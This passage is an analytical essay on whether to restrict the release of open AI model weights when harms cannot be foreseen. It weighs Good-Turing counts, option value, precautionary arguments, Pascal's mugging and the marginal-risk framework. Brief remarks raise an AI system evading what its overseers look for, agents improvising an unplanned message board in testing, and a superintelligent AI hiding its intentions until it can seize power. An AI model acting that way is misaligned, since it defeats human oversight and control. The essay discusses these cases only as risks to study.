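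The worst problem for security is that the missing mass measures how often new things happen, not how bad they are. Suppose one use in a thousand leads to a new type of harm. If each of those harms costs $100, the average loss is 10 cents per use. If one in a million of them costs $10 billion instead, the average loss is about $10 per use, although the missing mass is the same. Testers would need about a billion uses to expect to see one $10 billion harm.

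A developer that hosts its own model can meet more of these conditions. Each month, it could take a random sample of the misuse it detects among real users, sort it into types, and count the types that appear only once. This would miss any misuse the developer fails to detect, and it wouldn't measure severity. But if the count stayed high, users would still be discovering new kinds of misuse, which would be a good reason not to publish the weights yet.

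### Writing down catastrophes

People can try to imagine more risks instead of trying to measure the ones they haven't imagined. Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to do this routinely, called "dark speculation".

The US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium went off on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. Nobody has ever carried out such an attack, but insurers can use these details because they know which buildings and workers they cover nearby.

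For AI, an agency would write an equally detailed story, perhaps about a terrorist who uses a model to help make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, people who price risks for insurers, would estimate how likely the event is and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publish the results, and write the next story. Each round would identify and price one catastrophe that nobody had imagined before.

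In the mathematical model, each kind of catastrophe happens at random at an average rate λ and does average damage ξ, so the expected loss is λξ a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and allows for a given imagined catastrophe only with probability π. On average, that analyst leaves out (1 − π)λξ. Suppose the underwriters expect a particular attack once in 200 years, at a cost of $20 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, and an analyst with a 30 percent chance of allowing for the attack would on average miss $70 million of it. The analyst would also underestimate how much losses can vary. Organised speculation helps most in the early rounds, and it helps less if other analysts get better at imagining dangers on their own.

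I find this result less impressive than it looks, because it treats the underwriters' figures as the standard. The model assumes that their errors about damage average out to zero and that nobody working informally could do better. Under those assumptions, leaving out a scenario must make an estimate worse. But no real catastrophe has tested the underwriters' figures, and if they are ten times too high, an analyst who ignores the scenario may be closer to the truth.

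Carpenter and colleagues consider that frightened underwriters might exaggerate a danger enough to make a regulator ban a model. Their main protection is keeping the two jobs separate, so that a vivid story still has to convince sceptical people who didn't write it. They also warn that regulators shouldn't adopt the strictest policy just because someone can imagine a world-ending catastrophe.

Some harms will remain unimagined however many stories the agency writes. Carpenter and colleagues leave these harms out of the estimate and note that analysts who speculate a lot may become overconfident and underestimate them. Writers may also keep producing variations on stories they already know. Publishing the stories could help attackers, or help an AI system avoid whatever its overseers are looking for.

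One could apply the Good-Turing estimate to the scenarios by asking several teams to write them independently and counting those that only one team thought of. If there were many, it would be much too early to stop writing. But the count would measure how many more scenarios the teams could come up with, and a danger that none of them could think of would not affect it.

### Leaving room for "something else"

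An analyst can give unimagined harms a probability as a group instead of leaving them out. This means adding "something we haven't thought of" to the list of harms and assigning it, say, 10 percent. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all hypothesis. It lets the probabilities add up to one even though the list doesn't name every harm.

It is less clear what the analyst should do on discovering one of the missing possibilities. The standard Bayesian rule covers learning that something is true, not learning that it is possible. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the second case, called reverse Bayesianism. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) explains that this rule keeps the relative likelihoods of the old possibilities the same. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes this as π<sub>1</sub>(E)/π<sub>1</sub>(F) = π<sub>0</sub>(E)/π<sub>0</sub>(F),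 where E and F are events the analyst already knew about, π<sub>0</sub> gives their probabilities before the discovery, and π<sub>1</sub> gives them afterwards.

For example, suppose an analyst thinks the worst misuse of a model will be either hacking, with a probability of two thirds, or fraud, with a probability of one third. A colleague then points out that people could use the model to manipulate electricity prices, and the analyst gives this a probability of 10 percent. Under the rule, hacking falls to 60 percent and fraud to 30 percent, so hacking is still twice as likely as fraud.

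The rule doesn't explain why electricity prices should get 10 percent instead of 1 or 50. It also seems wrong when the discovery is relevant to the old possibilities. When OpenAI learned that its agents had improvised a message board, it had a new danger to add to its list, but it also had reason to raise its estimate of how likely accidents during testing were relative to attacks by outsiders. *Beyond Uncertainty* discusses counterexamples to the rule. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) proposes a different rule, under which a discovery can make people more uncertain, because they don't yet know how to interpret it, or less uncertain, because it teaches them something about what they had been missing.

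Many philosophers think that catch-all hypotheses are defective and that orthodox Bayesianism therefore can't cope with new possibilities. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disagrees, arguing that becoming aware of something means getting better at telling possibilities apart. On this view, "something else" already covered the manipulation of electricity prices, and the colleague's remark allowed the analyst to separate it from the other possibilities.

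For a decision about releasing a model, it matters more whether people can reasonably expect a surprise without knowing what it will be. *Beyond Uncertainty* argues that they can, and that a mostly standard Bayesian model can represent this. In one example, based on Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might become a pest itself. The real moth worked very well, but some other species Australians introduced to control pests did not. Somebody who knows this history has reason to expect trouble from the next introduced species, even if they can't say what kind.

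I think this is the most promising way to defend a probability for unknown unknowns, because it relies on a record of similar decisions. But the record has to include pleasant surprises too. *Beyond Uncertainty* also describes Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904, when some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. Climate change played no part in the decision, but today it is one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. A catch-all for a model's release should likewise include the possibility of unforeseen benefits.

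Karni and Vierø later extended their theory to people who know that they are unaware of something. But theories of this kind only provide rules for keeping beliefs consistent, and an analyst who gives the catch-all a probability of 0.01 percent can be just as consistent as one who gives it 20 percent.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Without a count or a record of similar cases, an analyst has to estimate the probability of a risk by judgement. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on such estimates. They think people should ask for evidence when given a forecast of human extinction from AI, just as they would if told there was an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years.

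They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to point to similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a reliable theory. That works fairly well for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but nobody has such a theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it. That leaves only the third way, which is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement.

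These judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median among people with strong forecasting records was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and a quarter of those with strong forecasting records gave close to zero.

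A good track record can't settle who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. To be 95 percent sure that the first would score better, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another.

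Narayanan and Kapoor also make a moral argument. They say a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation they can assess, especially when the limits burden some people more than others. Their example is restricting open models. People who would benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk, and a forecaster's estimate that the risk is 5 percent would do little to explain why.

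Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about extinction risk, so it doesn't apply equally to every security harm. Insurers and security researchers have records of break-ins, thefts and software flaws, which give some basis for estimating how often a moderately harmful surprise might happen. There is no comparable record of surprises that kill tens of thousands of people. The argument for restriction relies mostly on harms of that size, where the objection is strongest.

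Forecasters have to allow for unknown unknowns, including the possibility that their own model is wrong. No model can calculate the probability that it is wrong, so I think this part of a forecast is always a guess. But ignoring the possibility would also be a guess, and probably a worse one.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are "likely to increase" existential risk. A reader pointed out in the comments that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and a sensible policy should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

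Another reader noted that policymakers need to know how much difference a policy would make, which they can't learn from a probability of disaster. The same applies to unknown unknowns. Even with a reliable probability of an unforeseen catastrophe, policymakers wouldn't know how much of the danger a restriction would remove.

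## Does the risk of irreversible harm justify restriction?

Even if both sides agreed that publishing a model's weights had some chance of causing a severe harm that nobody foresaw, they could still disagree about whether to restrict the model, because restriction also has drawbacks and may not prevent the harm. Supporters of restriction usually answer that a developer that waits can still publish next year, but one that publishes can't take the weights back. That is true, and in the 1970s economists worked out how to value keeping such a choice open, which depends mostly on what people do while they wait.

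### What a delay is worth

The idea of option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until you know more, comes from decisions about wild land. A government that holds off on damming a valley can still build the dam later, but it can't get the valley back once it's flooded. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is usually credited with showing that this irreversibility should make the government more reluctant to build if it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth.

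In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) calculated the option value of preserving a remote part of Mexico where a search had found a wild relative of maize that breeders hoped would yield a perennial crop. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and of preserving it at $0.76 billion. Yet preserving it had an option value of about $0.33 billion, so developers should have held off unless starting at once would earn at least that much more than preserving the land in the meantime. This result holds even for someone who doesn't dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome.

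Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. A release would benefit society by $10 million in each of two years, but has a probability p of causing a loss of $1,500 million. Releasing now is worth 20 − 1,500p million dollars on average. The developer could instead wait a year for a perfect test and release the model only if it passed. Waiting is worth 10(1 − p) million on average, because society loses the first year's benefit and gets the second year's only if the model is safe. The two options are equal when p is about 0.67 percent, and waiting is better when p is higher.

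| Chance of the loss | Release now | Wait a year for a perfect test | Wait a year, learn nothing, then release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18.5 | 9.99 | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 12.5 | 9.95 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 9.9 | −5 |
| 2% | −10 | 9.8 | −20 |

The last column is always 10 lower than the first because, if nobody learns anything or builds any defences during the year, society loses a year's benefit and still faces the same risk. When p is above 1.33 percent, never releasing the model (worth zero) is better than releasing it now, but that supports a ban rather than a delay. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, likewise counts value from waiting only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

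No real test is perfect. If a test catches only half of the dangerous models, p has to be above 1.34 percent before waiting beats releasing now, and at that level a ban is better than either. In this example, a delay for testing is the best choice only if the test would catch at least slightly more than half of the dangerous models. A year of testing might well do that for dangers that testers know to look for, but there seems to be little reason to expect it to catch half of the dangers that nobody has thought of.

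Building defences is more promising, because people can make backups, fix software faster and practise recovering from attacks without knowing what the attack will be. If a year of this work cut the loss from 1,500 to 300, waiting would be the best choice for p between 0.83 and 3.33 percent. The defences have to cut the loss by more than half to make waiting worthwhile, because a year's delay loses half of the benefit. If the model stayed useful for ten years, the defences would only have to cut the loss by more than a tenth. But better models replace old ones quickly, so two years is probably the more realistic assumption.

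Fisher and Hanemann also assume that people learn equally fast whether or not they go ahead. That makes sense for a wild plant, since botanists learn about it by studying it, not by ploughing up its habitat. It makes much less sense for an AI model if it takes a million users to find out what the model can do. A developer can still learn from users by offering the model only on its own servers for the first year. If hosting provides 6 of the year's 10 units of benefit, and users reveal any danger, the plan is worth 6 + 10(1 − p), and it beats immediate release once p is above about 0.27 percent. This calculation leaves out any harm people do through the hosted service, but it shows why hosting first is much easier to justify than withholding the model from everyone.

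Anyone who argues for delay has to estimate roughly how likely the harm is and how large the loss would be, and explain what people will learn or build in the meantime.

### Ruin, fat tails and bounded awareness

Some people argue that if the possible loss is bad enough, we don't need to know its probability. They usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls weak versions like this a truism, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain of a fire. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes strong versions as requiring regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence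 is speculative and the costs are high. Weighing option value is compatible with the weak rule, but restricting a model over dangers nobody can name or measure requires something closer to the strong one.

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, by Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), is the best-known attempt to limit the strong rule to cases that deserve it. They would apply the rule only to ruin, meaning a loss from which a whole system can't recover, such as human extinction. Small risks of ruin add up. If each release of a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation, forty releases would carry a risk of about 0.4 percent, but 10,000 releases would carry a risk of about 63 percent. Someone who accepts every such risk because it is small will almost certainly be ruined in the end. Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin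 as infinite, because it lasts for ever. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

The argument from irreversible harm suits unknown unknowns because it doesn't require anyone to describe the harm. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can judge whether damage could spread through a system even if they don't know what the damage will be. They use this to distinguish genetically modified crops, which can cross-breed with wild plants, from small amounts of nuclear power, where the effects of an accident stay local. Open weights resemble the crops in some ways, since people copy them freely and an attack on one widely used program can affect computers all over the world.

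But a release can be impossible to undo without causing harm that is impossible to recover from. Hugging Face closed the holes in its systems after the break-in, and even an attack that cost $10 billion would leave nearly everyone alive to repair the damage. Taleb and colleagues recommend ordinary risk management for harms like these, and warn that people often mistake local harm for ruin. Their argument supports restricting a model only if there is some reason to think it could bring down a whole society. Even then, they prefer removing the source of a danger to adding new interventions against it, which they say are "almost guaranteed to induce unforeseen consequences". Not publishing a model fits that advice well, but a new licensing agency with inspectors and monitored computer chips would be the kind of intervention they warn against.

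Weitzman (2009) makes a related argument about fat tails in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Wealth has a fat-tailed distribution, so a single billionaire can own more than a whole town, whereas extreme values of a thin-tailed quantity like body weight are so rare that nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. If losses are fat-tailed, the worst case can matter more than all the others combined. Weitzman showed that ignorance itself fattens the tail, because people with few observations can't tell how widely outcomes vary and have to allow for enormous variation.

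For some ways of valuing losses, the average over these possibilities then grows without limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem. Capping the worst loss gives a usable answer, but that answer depends heavily on the cap. In one of his illustrations, a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life would justify giving up 83 percent of consumption to prevent it.

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of possible catastrophes to which the theorem might apply, but he wanted people to decide case by case. The release of a new kind of model seems a reasonable candidate, since there are few earlier cases and nobody has a good theory of the damage. He doubted that modified crops were a serious worry. He reasoned that nature has already tried endless combinations of genes over millions of years, so a combination that suits farmers is unlikely to take over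 the wild. Taleb and colleagues also appeal to this long natural trial, but they conclude that modified crops are dangerous because engineers bypass it. Two of the best-known arguments from extreme outcomes therefore lead to nearly opposite conclusions about the same technology. The mathematics shows how much a fat tail would matter, but you still have to know something about crops, or about AI models, to judge whether there is one.

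The economists Grant and Quiggin address unknown unknowns directly in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (2012). They imagine a decision-maker who knows from the gaps in her earlier lists of dangers that her current list is incomplete. She can't assign probabilities to the missing dangers, but she can reasonably expect that there are some. If most surprises are unpleasant, analysing only the listed dangers will make unfamiliar projects look better than they are, and a rule in favour of caution can correct for that.

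Grant and Quiggin's strong rule excludes any plan that might lead to an unpleasant surprise, as long as the decision-maker has an alternative that can't. They found this too cautious. It would even stop her from paying for a study of the dangers, because the study might lead her to cancel the project, and then she would have spent the money for nothing. Their modified rule lets her go ahead if she has a fallback that limits the damage. Suppose a project looks likely to earn 10, and a study costing 2 would reveal any hidden hazard in time to cancel. She gains 8 if there is no surprise and loses 2 if there is one. With a 30 percent chance of a surprise, she gains 5 on average, which is better than doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin prove that when such a fallback exists, the modified rule does better than the strong one if a surprise is less likely than not.

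A hosted model has a fallback of this kind, because the developer can switch it off, while published weights have none. This argument seems to me the most useful of the three precautionary arguments for AI, since it doesn't require infinite losses and it favours a specific course of action, hosting a powerful model before publishing it. But Grant and Quiggin accept that their rule makes sense only if the decision-maker has a secure alternative. In their example, she can reject the project and carry on as before. A government that withholds an AI model can't count on that, because other developers will keep publishing models and attackers will keep working.

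### Restriction can cause surprises too

Sunstein's main objection to strong precaution is that there may be no safe alternative. He thinks the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every available choice has some risk. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A rule against running risks would forbid both nuclear power and coal. Sunstein suggests that people miss this because they feel losses more strongly than missed gains and focus on one danger at a time.

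*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) makes the fullest case in the AI debate that restriction could be the more dangerous choice. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, wrote it in response to the proposals by Anderljung and colleagues. He argues that a restricted service will always be much less powerful than the full model behind it. If only a few companies have full models, anyone who wants power will try to train one, steal one, or get a job at one of the companies. Everyone else, including the outside experts who could have found and countered new threats, will have weaker tools to protect themselves. Howard thinks this imbalance could destroy society.

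The safety filters that hindered Hugging Face's investigation are a small but real example of restrictions weakening defenders. Howard has much less evidence for his larger prediction that restricting models would lead to collapse. He gives no probability for it, and no date by which we would know he was wrong. His argument therefore has some of the same faults as the argument from unknown unknowns, and a government that won't act on unmeasured fears about releasing models shouldn't act on such fears about restricting them either. But concentrated power is a specific danger with a long history, so people can watch for early signs of it.

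Howard also uses the option-value argument, but applies it to laws. He wants governments to hold off on regulating because they will learn more over time and because a bad regulation may be impossible to undo. As an example of a bad solution that lasted, he quotes a comparison with leaded petrol. Lead solved a real engine problem, and less harmful solutions existed, but companies made so much money from lead that it took legislation to get the alternatives developed.

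Supporters of restriction reply that harm and benefit aren't symmetrical if only the harm is irreversible. The two-year example supports this reply. Suppose p is 1 percent, and the release also has a 1 percent chance of an unforeseen gain of 1,500. On average the unforeseen gain and loss cancel out, so releasing now is worth 20. Waiting a year for a perfect test is worth 0.99 × (10 + 15), or about 24.8, because the developer avoids the loss and keeps nearly all of the chance of the gain. So even if a release is just as likely to do unforeseen good as unforeseen harm, on the same scale, there can still be a reason to wait.

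The calculation assumes that the gain will be just as large a year later. If waiting destroys more than about a third of it, releasing now is better. An unforeseen way to make cheaper batteries would probably keep most of its value. An unforeseen defence would be worth far less if the attack it could have stopped came during the delay, and a new treatment can't help people who died waiting for it. Openness has often brought benefits that sceptics didn't expect. Howard mentions Wikipedia and the open-source software that runs much of the internet. But critics of restriction rarely say how much a delay would have reduced those benefits.

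Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Weitzman noticed this problem in climate policy, where greenhouse gas emissions could turn out to be an expensive mistake that nobody can undo, but so could huge investments in clean technology that wasn't needed. A six-month delay that ends unless somebody renews it is fairly easy to reverse. A licensing system is harder to get rid of, because the companies with licences profit from keeping others out. A legislature can still repeal a bad law eventually, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But this difference shrinks the longer a restriction lasts and the more people come to depend on it.

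### The printing press

We have reason to distrust an argument for restricting AI if it would also have stopped earlier inventions that we are glad to have. Howard compares AI models to computers and pen and paper, which anyone may make or use even though nobody can guarantee that criminals won't use them. Printing is perhaps the hardest case for supporters of restriction, because nobody in the fifteenth century could have shown that it was safe, foreseen most of its uses, or got rid of it once it had spread.

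Taleb and colleagues deny that their kind of caution would have blocked progress. They say that most progress came from tinkering, in which mistakes stayed small and people learned from them. They add that surviving past gambles is little evidence that those gambles were safe, just as surviving a round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe. Both points are fair, but neither explains why printing should have gone ahead and a new AI model shouldn't, since printing also changed whole societies in ways people couldn't reverse.

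Speed is a better way to distinguish AI models from printing presses. Presses took decades to spread across Europe, which gave people time to see what printing did and adjust. People can download a popular open-weight model millions of times in a month. This difference is a reason to release models more slowly, and a stronger one if the harm could also happen quickly.

The argument from option value is more modest. It would have justified delaying the printing press only if someone had expected to learn or prepare enough during the delay to make up for the lost books. It would never have justified waiting for printers to prove that no book could do harm. The comparison with printing is therefore a strong objection to withholding a model until it is proven safe, but only a weak objection to a few months of testing. The objection is stronger if governments delay every new model by a year, because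 the public would then always be a year behind.

The mere possibility of harm is little reason to restrict a model, since withholding it could also allow a catastrophe that someone would have used it to prevent. Even the strong versions of the precautionary principle that Sunstein criticises apply only when the harm has a minimum of scientific plausibility.

### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fortune tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a fortune large enough to outweigh your doubts if you decide strictly by expected value, and then you have to hand over the wallet.

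Someone can do the same thing with the two-year example by increasing the loss. With a loss of 1,500, waiting for a perfect test is worthwhile if p is above 0.67 percent. The threshold falls to 1 in 150,000 with a loss of 1.5 million, and to 1 in 150 million with a loss of 1.5 billion. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unimagined disaster is above or below 1 in 150 million, so whoever imagines the worst disaster can win the argument without offering any evidence.

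Sunstein observes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, so a low probability isn't by itself the flaw in the mugger's argument. The mugger makes the promise bigger and relies on the victim to leave its probability the same. The victim should lower it, because very few people can hand out fortunes, and even fewer can hand out enormous ones. Larger disasters should likewise be given lower probabilities. Shevlane and colleagues noted how hard it is to kill tens of thousands of people, and killing tens of millions is presumably much harder.

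How much weight extreme disasters deserve depends on how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If disasters ten times as large are a hundred times rarer, each step up in size adds less to the expected loss, and the most extreme scenarios can be ignored. If they are only ten times rarer, each step adds as much as the one before, and there is no size beyond which disasters can be ignored. This is an example of a very fat tail. Whether an argument about extreme risk is a Pascal's mugging or a sensible warning therefore depends on how fast the probability falls, which nobody has measured for AI models.

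The ruin argument is the most vulnerable to this objection because it treats the loss as infinite. Taleb and colleagues respond to the question of whether we should also take precautions against the Loch Ness monster by saying that it could harm only people at Loch Ness, so it poses no risk of ruin. That is true, but a mugger could threaten harm on a larger scale. They also say that we can treat some risks as practically zero because life on earth has survived trillions of natural variations. No such record exists for releasing AI models or for restricting them. If each could conceivably lead to extinction, the expected loss from both is infinite, and comparing the two gives no reason to choose either. Supporters of restriction have a stronger argument if they state a finite loss and explain why this model could cause one that large.

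### Waiting for the first small harm

A government could also let developers publish now and step in when something goes wrong. Scott Alexander argues for this in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He worries about advanced AI and doesn't expect open weights to be sustainable in the long run. But he thinks the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them, sometimes too strongly, as it did after the September 11 attacks. He therefore expects people who campaign for early restrictions to use up their influence and probably fail. He would campaign early only if waiting for the "first foreshock", the small harm that comes before a large one, would be too late.

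On this test, Alexander would act early against a superintelligent AI that wanted to take power, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He wouldn't act early against criminals who use open models for hacking, because he expects the government to react long before the internet collapses, though the criminals may cause billions of dollars of damage. He makes the same argument about biological weapons. Most terrorists who try to use them are very bad at it, and the median number of deaths in a list of such attacks by non-state groups is zero. He reasons that AI will make these attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier, and that an attack that kills two people instead of one will be enough to make the government panic.

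Alexander raises the strongest counterargument to his own argument. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time when AI makes them twice as deadly and the time when it makes them a thousand times as deadly. As an invented example, if attempts happen at random about once every two years and the interval lasts six months, the chance of no attempt in time to serve as a warning is 78 percent. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If it makes them ten times as frequent, the chance of no warning falls to about 8 percent. He also expects hacking to alarm people enough even if nobody attempts a biological attack.

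That last point matters for unknown unknowns, because a familiar harm could lead to restrictions that also prevent an unfamiliar one. Alexander also expects closed models to stay about six months ahead of open ones, so people could learn about a new danger before open models pose it. Both points give his plan some protection against harms nobody has imagined. But nobody can say whether an unimagined harm would start small. Harms caused by many people of varying skill probably would, because clumsy attempts usually accompany competent ones, but a harm that needs only one capable attacker might not. Even a small harm does not serve as a warning if nobody connects it with an AI model or if the damage takes years to appear.

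The plan's main weakness is that a ban after the warning could stop developers from publishing more capable models but couldn't remove the copies people already have. That is enough if a larger harm requires a better model, but not if people learn to get much more out of the same model, as researchers did when they tested GPT-4 Turbo on software flaws. A ban on new releases will come too late if the first harm from an open model is small only because its users are still inexperienced.

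## Who should have to prove their case?

Alexander's plan lets developers publish until something goes wrong, so people who want a restriction have to point to a harm first. MIRI's proposal instead puts the burden on developers, who would have to be confident that no significant harm would follow before they published anything. When nobody can name the danger, who has to prove their case largely decides the outcome, because supporters of restriction can't show that an unimagined harm will happen and developers can't show that it won't.

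The burden of proof has two parts, which people in the AI debate often treat as one. One side has to produce the evidence, and one side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, but these needn't be the same side. A government could make a developer test a model and hand over the results, yet allow the release unless the results showed a serious danger. The burden also varies among other products. A drug company has to show a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a publisher can print a book without showing anyone that it is harmless.

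### Naming the threat first

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing the case against open models by looking at marginal risk, the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models or older tools such as web search. Its 25 authors included academics at Princeton and Stanford, and staff of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models.

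Their method borrows from computer security and has six steps. One of the threats they applied it to was attackers using a model to search software for flaws:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is hackers, working alone, in small groups or for a state, who automate the search for flaws.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzing and free hacking tools.
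3. Describe the existing defences. Companies put several layers of protection around their systems and pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with one.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They can use the same models to search their own software first.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in the models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

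In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low on this evidence. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators let people with no special skill make such images, sometimes on a phone, and had already caused clear harm. So the method can produce findings against open models when the evidence supports them.

The conclusion about hacking is now out of date. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, nearly matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, so it is less safe to assume that defenders will have better tools. The sixth step helps here by showing later readers which assumptions to recheck.

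Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. All seven at least partly identified a threat, but four gave no evidence that open models added to it. One of those four was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues that supplied part of the argument for restriction. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show by itself that open models make society less safe.

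The first step can't be completed for unknown unknowns. Someone who can't say what the threat is has nothing to compare with web search, no defences to list and no evidence to look for, so the other five steps can't begin. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "does not account for *unknown unknowns*" and expect people to need other methods for them. They also say the framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or what society loses without it. Companies' own safety policies have a similar gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers such policies especially valuable for risks that a model makes worse than existing tools do, and a company can't make that comparison for a risk it hasn't thought of.

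There is good reason to insist on a named threat, because a developer can answer the charge that its model helps people write phishing emails but not the charge that it might cause some unspecified harm. Still, if nobody has named a threat, the framework gives no estimate of the risk, so it would be a mistake to treat the risk as zero.

The broader idea of marginal risk still applies to unknown unknowns. If the public can already download a model with similar abilities, most of the harmful uses nobody has thought of are already possible, and releasing another such model adds little risk. The unknown risk therefore comes mostly from models that are much more capable than those people can already download. The existence of a similar closed model is less reassuring, because the company can withdraw it if someone discovers a dangerous use.

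### A baseline that rises with each release

A developer that compares its model with existing ones is using a baseline that changes with each release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large increase in overall risk. More than 100 experts contributed to that report, and Kapoor and Bommasani were in its writing group.

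Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack in any year is 1 percent without AI, and each new model adds 0.2 percentage points. A regulator that objects only when a model adds more than 0.5 percentage points to the existing risk would approve every model. After 25 releases, the chance would be 6 percent. If the regulator had instead compared the total risk with the risk without AI, it would have objected at the third release.

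*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which of these comparisons they are making. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also made comparisons with competitors' models in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy let it relax its safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, though it promised to stay more protective than that developer. Williams and colleagues argue that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

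The companies reason that extra safeguards achieve little if a criminal can use the other model instead. That is sometimes true, but Williams and colleagues point out that it fails for harms that grow with the number of users, and for attackers who combine two models with different strengths. The same reasoning can also excuse almost any risk. If three developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.9 percent. Stopping any one developer would lower it only to 99 percent, so each could truthfully say it added less than one percentage point. The discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs* includes a similar calculation and a broader complaint that marginal risk has become an established justification for unacceptable risk-taking.

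Older industries set limits on total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. This limit applies whatever the cause, so in principle it covers causes nobody has thought of. Aircraft makers can work with such a limit because they have long records of how parts fail. AI developers mostly use thresholds for what a model can do instead, which are a poor guide to how likely anyone is to get hurt.

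A limit on total risk also has a drawback when nobody can recall a release. In the example above, the risk is already 6 percent when the developer of the 26th model asks for permission, and refusing would prevent only another 0.2 percentage points. Somebody therefore has to set the limit before the early releases have used it up. Better defences can also lower the total, which a simple sum of the margins leaves out. Nobody can calculate that sum for unknown unknowns, and the accumulation is a reason for caution only if each new model brings some dangers that earlier ones didn't.

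New kinds of harm pose another problem for the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical records to estimate how much harm people would do without AI, but notes that no such baseline exists for cases where humans lose control of an AI system. If nothing similar could happen without AI, the marginal risk equals the total risk.

### The NTIA's decision to monitor

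In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open weights. The NTIA conducted it and received 332 comments, including MIRI's. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The agency couldn't tell whether open models added more risk than benefit.

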